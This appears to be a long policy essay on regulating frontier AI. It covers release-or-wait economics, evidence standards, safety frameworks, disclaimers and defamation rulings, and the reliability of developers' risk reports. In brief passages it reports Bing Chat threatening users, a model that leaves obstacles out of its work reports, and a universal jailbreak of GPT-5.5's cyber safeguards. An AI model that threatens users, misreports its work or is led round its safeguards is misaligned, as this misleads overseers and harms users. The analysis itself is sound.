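Economists have tried to work out when it is worth waiting for better evidence. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 100 a year for two years, with a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 1,500. Releasing it now is worth 200 − 0.1 × 1,500, or 50 on average. If the only alternative were a permanent ban, the government should allow the release.

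The government could instead wait a year. If tests during that year are certain to reveal any danger, it can block the model in the 10% of cases where the danger is real and release it in the other 90%. One year of benefits remains, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100, or 90. That is better than releasing now, even though the delay gives up half the benefits.

But if only release could reveal the danger, the government would know no more at the end of the year than it did at the start. Releasing the model at that point would bring a benefit of 100 against an expected loss of 150, so the government would do better to ban it, and waiting would have no value.

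Real tests fall somewhere in between. If *s* is the chance that tests find a danger that is really there, and they never condemn a safe model, then waiting and releasing whatever passes is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (1 − *s*) × (100 − 1,500) = 140*s* − 50.

This exceeds 50 only if *s* is above about 71%. If the chance of disaster were below about 7%, rather than 10%, releasing now would be better than waiting even for a perfect test.

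*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have already adopted the new technology will be unable to switch back. Society does not know whether a disaster is coming, but grows more confident that none is as time passes without one. If µ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is, then µ falls at the rate λµ(1 − µ) while none has struck.

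The two economists illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and a 50% chance that a sector that adopts the technology cannot switch back. Ten years without a disaster would lower the 20% to about 13%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. Because confidence grows so slowly, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

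Faster progress should mean slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little compared with very large gains later on. This result depends on the damage in each sector being larger than the benefits, and it can reverse when the damage is small. It also depends heavily on the 20% figure, which Acemoglu and Lensman got by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The years they give are best read as an illustration of how caution works rather than a timetable.

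Another of their results, which needs less precise numbers, is that a company that pays for only part of the damage it might cause will adopt a dangerous technology too early, even if it judges the risk correctly. One remedy they propose is to bar the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen, and let other sectors use it freely.

Their model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use, in which wider adoption makes it more likely that someone will notice the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists some harms that are hard to assess without real deployment, such as misinformation,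 disruption to education and job losses.

Suppose the government can reverse adoption, and that a year of full use always reveals the harm. Let *b* be the yearly benefit, *d* the yearly damage if the technology is harmful, µ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second year. Full release is then worth

*b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b*.

The last term is the second year's benefit, which society keeps only if the technology turns out to be safe. In the earlier example, suppose the loss is 750 for each year of use and stops when the government withdraws the model. With no discounting, release is now worth 100 − 75 + 90 = 115, while waiting for a perfect test is still worth 90.

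| Assumption | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irreversible loss; tests always find the danger | 50 | 90 |
| Irreversible loss; tests find the danger half the time | 50 | 20 |
| Irreversible loss; only release could reveal the danger | 50 | 0 |
| Loss of 750 a year that stops on withdrawal; tests always find the danger | 115 | 90 |

When nobody can reverse adoption, Gans's advice depends on what the government would otherwise have done. If it would have released the technology in full, it may need to hold back. If it would have banned the technology, it may gain from a limited release, since the technology could turn out to be safe.

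A limited release works well when the harm grows with the number of users, but badly when one user could cause all of it. In the original example, suppose that releasing the model to a tenth of users brings a tenth of the benefit, risks a tenth of the loss, and reveals a real danger nine times out of ten. Starting with this release is worth about 73, more than releasing to everyone at once. But if a single attacker could cause the whole loss of 1,500, even a small release puts all of it at risk, and the value falls to about −50, which is worse than a ban. Gans's case for learning by use is therefore much stronger for harm to schools than for an engineered pandemic.

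### How much evidence should a new rule need?

When Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to stick to existing rules until they understood what risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

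There is a good case for this view, since a rule based on a guess may be hard to remove. The biology trial gives it some support, because a regulator who relied on benchmarks in 2025 would probably have overestimated how much AI helped novices in the laboratory.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

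Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign of delay. They point out that Bommasani's 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. That complaint is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because the industry was casting doubt on strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas the evidence on catastrophic harm from AI is thin.

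They are more persuasive on why evidence remains scarce. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing because a plaintiff could find the documents, so legislators who wait for companies to volunteer such evidence may wait a long time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how the developer works, for example by requiring it to register large models, assess their risks or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 aims for process rules, which also include outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States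 had fully achieved only one as of February 2025, the creation of a government AI institute.

Many advocates of evidence-based policy have come to a similar position. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) counts forecasts, modelling and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. It recommends more disclosure, outside assessment and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) also want policy to help produce evidence faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that governments set up reporting systems that generate evidence.

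Process rules have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, and they are probably right about registration alone. Outside assessments cost much more, although the largest developers have already promised to do some of this work. Another worry is that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but answer that legislators would then be acting on what they had learned, as evidence-based policy is meant to work.

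A harder problem is what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer could run a trial as careful as the one in biology, publish it in full, and still leave the regulator unsure whether to allow the release. Process rules better inform that decision, but someone still has to make it under uncertainty.

### Resilience and if-then commitments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can put useful numbers on the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." If they are right, the 10% in the worked example and the 20% in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are little more than guesses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose that governments focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, while gathering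 better evidence. This includes strengthening computer security and public health, which would be worthwhile even if the feared AI attacks never came. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then do more damage.

Better defences can change whether it is better to release now or wait. If they cut the loss in the example from 1,500 to 750, releasing now is worth 125, even if the loss remains irreversible, while waiting for a perfect test is still worth 90. Releasing now is better whenever the loss is below 1,100. A government can reduce the damage an attack would do even if it is unsure how likely an attack is.

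Defences take time to build, and attackers may get the new capability first. A hospital cannot replace its old software in the few months between models. Some losses are also permanent. Resilience is therefore a strong reason to spend money on defence now, but a weaker reason to allow a particular release before the defences exist.

If-then commitments tie precautions to what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model gains that capability, the developer must delay release or further development unless certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

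Many companies' safety frameworks follow this design. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The approach requires evidence of a capability, which a developer may obtain before anyone is harmed. It places little burden on developers while their models remain below the threshold.

But somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 had failed to rule out that their models could help novices make weapons, but they had not established that the models could. The wording of a commitment's condition therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. Weak tests will let dangerous models through if the commitment takes effect only on proof of a capability, and will restrict harmless ones if it takes effect whenever a developer cannot rule the capability out.

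A voluntary commitment also lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). The company's reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one developer may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a danger threshold is most likely to matter in a close race, when the revised policy no longer promises a pause. A law could hold every competitor it covers to the same condition.

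### The argument over slowing down

In 2026 the debate moved from individual releases to the speed of the whole industry. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" urged slower development, and on 12 September Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

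President Trump rejected the idea. He said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Later that month he promised never to "stifle" the technology (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can hold back without an agreement or an order. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies have reasons to be careful, since they would lose customers after a disaster and perhaps face lawsuits.

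Delays by individual companies show that they have some private incentive to slow down, but Acemoglu and Lensman's result on private damage suggests that this incentive may be too weak. A company weighs the harm to itself, and the harm to everyone else could be many times larger. An agreed slowdown has an incentive problem too, because it could protect the leading companies from competitors trying to catch up.

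Slower development also does little good unless people use the time to learn something or build defences. In the worked example, the year's delay helps only because tests might reveal the danger. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies addresses this need most directly, and it would be useful even without a slowdown. It would be less help with harms that appear only when millions of people use a model.

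The best argument for Trump's position is competition from abroad. If a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous model while American companies wait a year, the United States gives up a year of benefits and faces the loss anyway. How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign developer is and whether its government would accept similar limits. Amodei's call for international cooperation is an attempt to get foreign governments to accept such limits, but until they do, his proposal for companies to coordinate would have to work without their cooperation.

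## Whom does a disclaimer protect?

A warning to users is the lightest of the six rules, and AI companies already issue warnings voluntarily. The most familiar is the line below ChatGPT's text box, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and users should check important information. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 went further. They offered the service "as is", told users not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice, and limited the company's liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was higher. A model may also add a notice to an answer, such as a reminder that it is not a doctor.

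Such notices can serve three legal purposes. They can warn of a danger, and a company that sells a product with a hidden danger is generally liable if it gives no warning. They can limit a company's obligations under a contract, since "as is" withdraws the promise the law would otherwise imply that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. They can also affect what a reasonable user would believe, which matters when a court decides whether a false statement misled anyone. A notice may serve one of these purposes but not another. "Check important information" may persuade a judge that a user should have doubted an answer, but it does not excuse a dangerous design that the company could have fixed cheaply.

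### Where the law ignores them

In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code lets sellers disclaim implied promises about their goods. But courts will normally refuse to enforce a clause that limits damages for personal injury from consumer goods, because the Code presumes that such a clause is unconscionable. Most states also stop manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability for injuries from a defective new product. These rules were written for physical goods, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service. If it is a service, a company can limit its liability more, though many states still refuse to excuse gross negligence. Courts usually enforce a cap on liability for financial losses in a contract between two businesses.

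EU law is stricter. Under a 1993 directive, unfair terms do not bind consumers, and the directive's list of suspect terms begins with those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and forbids companies to contract out of liability. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover reputational harm or purely financial loss, which most court rulings on chatbot errors have been about so far.

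### The radio host and the airline

Mark Walters hosts two syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl was on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and knew that ChatGPT's information ended before the lawsuit began. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

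Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia let the case go forward in January 2024 without explaining her reasons in detail, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. On 19 May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The disclaimers helped OpenAI in two ways. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Cason held that "a reasonable user like Riehl", who had been warned repeatedly and had seen ChatGPT invent things before, would not have believed the summary without trying to verify it. She also counted the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered no expert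 to contradict him.

Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that he said it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information. The argument has some force, because a company should not be able to excuse any error by predicting that errors will happen. But knowing that some answers will be wrong is different from knowing that a particular answer is wrong. Cason held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. She also rejected his claim that releasing a chatbot known to invent things is negligent in itself, reasoning that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were.

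Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he had not asked for the retraction he needed to claim punitive damages. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the case was so weak that it offers little guidance. Cason did not have to decide what happens when a reader believes a false answer, or when a company keeps repeating a falsehood after the victim complains. She also did not say whether the warnings would have been enough for a reader without Riehl's experience. Her ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind judges elsewhere.

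A Canadian case from the year before ended differently. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the discount.

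In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on the site and had not explained why customers should check one part against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so he did not have to decide whether a disclaimer in them would have protected the airline. His decision does not mention any warning in the chat.

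The two rulings are consistent, since both depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Riehl had several reasons to doubt ChatGPT's account of a lawsuit, and he could read the lawsuit itself. Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares. A disclaimer that "this chatbot can make mistakes" might not have protected Air Canada, because a customer has no better authority on the airline's prices than the airline.

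### Two rulings from 2026

Courts in 2026 have been less receptive to the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. None of the cited sources made that connection. According to a press account in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), Google argued that users could check the sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The Regional Court of Munich answered that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not usually excuse the person who made it. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction. This is an early ruling under German law, but the court rejected much the same reasoning that helped OpenAI in Georgia.

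In Delaware, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over AI answers that falsely accused him of rape, assault and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google pointed out that a disclaimer covers its AI's answers, but its three grounds for dismissal concerned publication, malice and damages. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI answer can be defamatory, so the argument that won the Walters case was not at issue.

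Starbuck alleges much of what Walters lacked. He says he complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to it twice in 2025, but the false answers continued. He also says a Google AI tool led one person who approached him to believe he had been at the Capitol. His claim that 2,843,917 users saw false statements about him is weaker, because the figure came from the same chatbot he accuses of fabrication. Adams had to take his allegations as true at this stage. She left the novel questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). If the case reaches trial, Google will have to explain why a general warning should protect it after Starbuck complained repeatedly.

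### Do chatbots still give warnings, and do people heed them?

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often models warn people who ask about their health. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 language models released since 2022 500 medical questions drawn from common internet searches, repeating each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

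GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included disclaimers in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The mix of companies changed from year to year, so the figures for a single developer are more informative. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from GPT-3.5 Turbo's 26.3% to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The rate also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

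The researchers also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. A simple average of the rates for the four 2025 models is about 10%. Disclaimers on images did become less common, but probably by much less than the researchers reported.

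*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted referrals and got a far more reassuring result. The researchers gave four models 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional. More urgent symptoms drew more urgent advice. The studies are compatible, because a model can stop describing its own limits and still send people to a doctor. The referral is probably more useful to a patient than the disclaimer.

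How often a model gives a disclaimer also depends on the kind of question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, such as ChatGPT 5, on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but in 28% of answers about images. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o gave no disclaimers on mammograms by November 2024. But in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, it included them in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. A regulator who wanted to require disclaimers would have to define them precisely and test for them across many kinds of question.

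There is less evidence on whether warnings change what people do. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had people put medical problems to voice assistants that were likely to give harmful advice. Some answers, chosen at random, came with a message not to act on the advice before talking to a physician. According to Reis and colleagues, people who heard the message were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. But the experiment asked people what they would do, and they may be less careful when they are in pain and can't get an appointment for weeks. Reis and colleagues also cite research in which disclaimers alone had little effect on what users thought or did, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

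A disclaimer that appears on every answer also cannot help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If every answer carries a disclaimer, each still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the disclaimer appeared on 80% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones, an answer with it would have about a 30% chance of being wrong, and one without it about a 1% chance. Current models' disclaimers may be far less selective than this. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful.

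### A market that runs on disclaimers

Makers of American dietary supplements can use a disclaimer in place of proving their claims to a regulator. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company may advertise that a pill "supports" memory or immunity without the prior approval a drug needs. The label must state that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to treat any disease. The company must have some evidence for the claim and must notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling the product, but it does not have to submit the evidence. If the FDA thinks a supplement is unsafe, the agency must prove it.

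The ephedra case shows the problem with that arrangement. Ephedra was a herbal stimulant that companies sold for weight loss, and the FDA did not ban it until 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks and strokes. One large seller, Metabolife, had collected more than 14,000 records of customers' health complaints, which no law required it to report. Starting in 2007, Congress required companies to report serious harm. Buyers could read in the disclaimer that the FDA had not checked the claims, but the disclaimer gave neither them nor the agency any information about the complaints Metabolife had collected.

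The Act also keeps thousands of mostly harmless products cheap and available, and full drug trials for each vitamin would be a waste. It works worst for the rare dangerous product, because buyers cannot tell it from the others by its label.

US law draws a similar line between wellness and medical software. Since 2016, software has not counted as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In July 2025 the FDA warned the company WHOOP that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although WHOOP described it as a wellness feature. In January 2026 the agency loosened its policy on low-risk wellness products. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now qualify as one if the maker offers the reading only for general wellness and meets other conditions.

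These rules depend heavily on what the maker says a product is for. This works reasonably well for a step counter but poorly for a general chatbot, which people consult about chest pain regardless of its terms of use. Reis and colleagues describe such chatbots as operating in a regulatory grey area, producing output like a medical device's without comprehensive rules for their use.

### What disclaimers are good for

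Disclaimers still have advantages that the heavier rules lack. A company can write one in an afternoon and change it when the model changes, so the pacing problem hardly affects them. They let people use an imperfect tool and decide for themselves how far to trust it. This works well when users can easily check the result, as a programmer can by running code, or as Riehl did by looking into the lawsuit. A specific warning is better still, because customers then know exactly what to check. OpenAI, for example, found that Astra tends to leave out obstacles when it reports on finished work.

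Holding developers liable may also lead them to provide fewer useful answers. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, the free-speech group FIRE describes two foragers who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. A US appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because it feared that authors would stop writing about anything risky. FIRE expects AI developers who face broad liability to withhold advice on subjects such as household chemicals and leaking roofs. The concern is fair for general information, though FIRE accepts that companion chatbots and agents that act in the world may raise different questions.

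All these advantages depend on the user being the person at risk. A warning protects anyone else only if it makes the user more careful. Riehl's caution protected Walters's reputation, but the Munich publishers had no way to make Google's users check the sources. This limit also applies to physical harm. One pending suit concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Contract terms don't protect the company much in such cases, because someone who never accepted them is generally free to sue.

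A warning that a model's output may be dangerous will not deter someone who uses the model to break into a hospital's network, because he wants the harmful result. Terms that forbid hacking let the developer close the attacker's account, but only after it has noticed him. In the July attack on Hugging Face, there was no customer to warn, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

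## How far can developers' own risk reports be trusted?

A published risk report can help people that a warning to users does not protect, because regulators and security firms can read it before anything goes wrong. But the report has to be accurate and reasonably complete, and reports vary a great deal. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi writes that Google gave a short overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, while Anthropic published 150 pages on Claude Opus 4.5. He complains that both companies mentioned some tests without disclosing their results.

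Readers can judge a risk report's reliability better by taking one claim and seeing how the developer got from a measurement to a conclusion than by looking at its length.

### One claim in the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. Such a doubling would bring more dangerous models sooner and leave everyone about half as long to test them and prepare. The conclusion depends on four steps.

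| Step | Basis | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster than before | An index of benchmark scores | Only for released models |
| AI accounts for a certain share of the speed-up | Internal data | No |
| The threshold is a sustained doubling due to AI | Anthropic's own policy | The wording, but not whether it is the right threshold |
| Anthropic is below the threshold | Anthropic's judgement | Not without the internal data |

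The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. If it used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. Outsiders can test released models, but the newest points on Anthropic's chart are models that nobody else can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. Including unreleased models affects the result. In the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported progress 1.7 times as fast as before. METR later arrived at 1.9 and, according to Infobae, explained that its figure was higher because it included such models.

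Anthropic also wrote the threshold and had revised it by August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to its policy.

Anthropic also says in the card that external testing produced consistent findings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR as one of two outside testers. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR (2026) states that it worked unpaid, that Anthropic could edit its summary, and that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader of the card could easily overestimate what the outside testing established.

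The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's 11-week study at Anthropic and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, as METR estimated, then AI alone made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, which is below the threshold of 2. But AI alone would reach that threshold if total progress were 2.25 times as fast, which is well inside the interval.

On these figures, Anthropic's conclusion in September was defensible but a much closer call than the card's summary suggests. Some of METR's evidence came from models that Anthropic finished after the card appeared. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought from reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

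Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from settling the question. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy. His argument is a good reason to withhold the details from the public and competitors, but a weak one for withholding them from a regulator with a duty of secrecy.

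### Comparisons, opinions and late fixes

Anthropic's claim about biological weapons in the same card relies on comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The company places Opus 5.5 below its "CB-2" threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. It reasons that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This is sensible, but if a developer compares each model mainly with the one before, small gains can add up without any single comparison showing a large one.

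Anthropic has also reworded that threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the old wording concerned a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new wording sounds harder to satisfy. Anthropic also decides what the threshold means, even though its own release depends on it.

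For some risks, the tests no longer help much. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's models max out its tests of autonomy, so that the company is now "going on vibes". The assessment of Opus 4.6, released in February, relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. The opinions of people who use a model every day are some evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat the survey, and the employees have a stake in the release. Such opinions can also be far off. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated their own productivity at about 12 times its normal level. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

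Claims about safeguards are also difficult to check, because developers keep changing the safeguards until the last moment. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours looking for a way around the model's protections against cyberattacks and found one that worked universally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, though it accepts that the model might well be safe.

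### What the frameworks commit companies to

A developer's safety framework determines what happens once a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what 12 companies promise in their frameworks. The researchers, from the group SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions, and each of these four areas has equal weight. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met in an exemplary way. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

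Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science. They did worst on risk analysis. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none published probabilities or severity scores for the dangers it described. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow standards to slip across the whole industry.

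These scores need care because Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately ambitious benchmark and graded documents rather than conduct. A careless company that promises a lot could outscore a careful one that writes little. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but the monitoring site AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, which covers 33 indicators including safety research, also rates Google DeepMind higher. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little. The more important and better supported finding is that the frameworks leave most of the important decisions to the companies.

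One of their examples is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, no longer included the thresholds.

Making frameworks binding could make them vaguer, at least at first. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer phrases like "as appropriate" to specific numbers.

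### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is no longer in force. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the pause pledge with regular risk reports and "roadmaps" of planned safety work (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Outsiders could hold Anthropic to its old pledge by asking whether its safeguards were adequate and, if not, whether it had stopped. Now that the condition is weaker, they depend more on the risk reports, which Anthropic writes itself.

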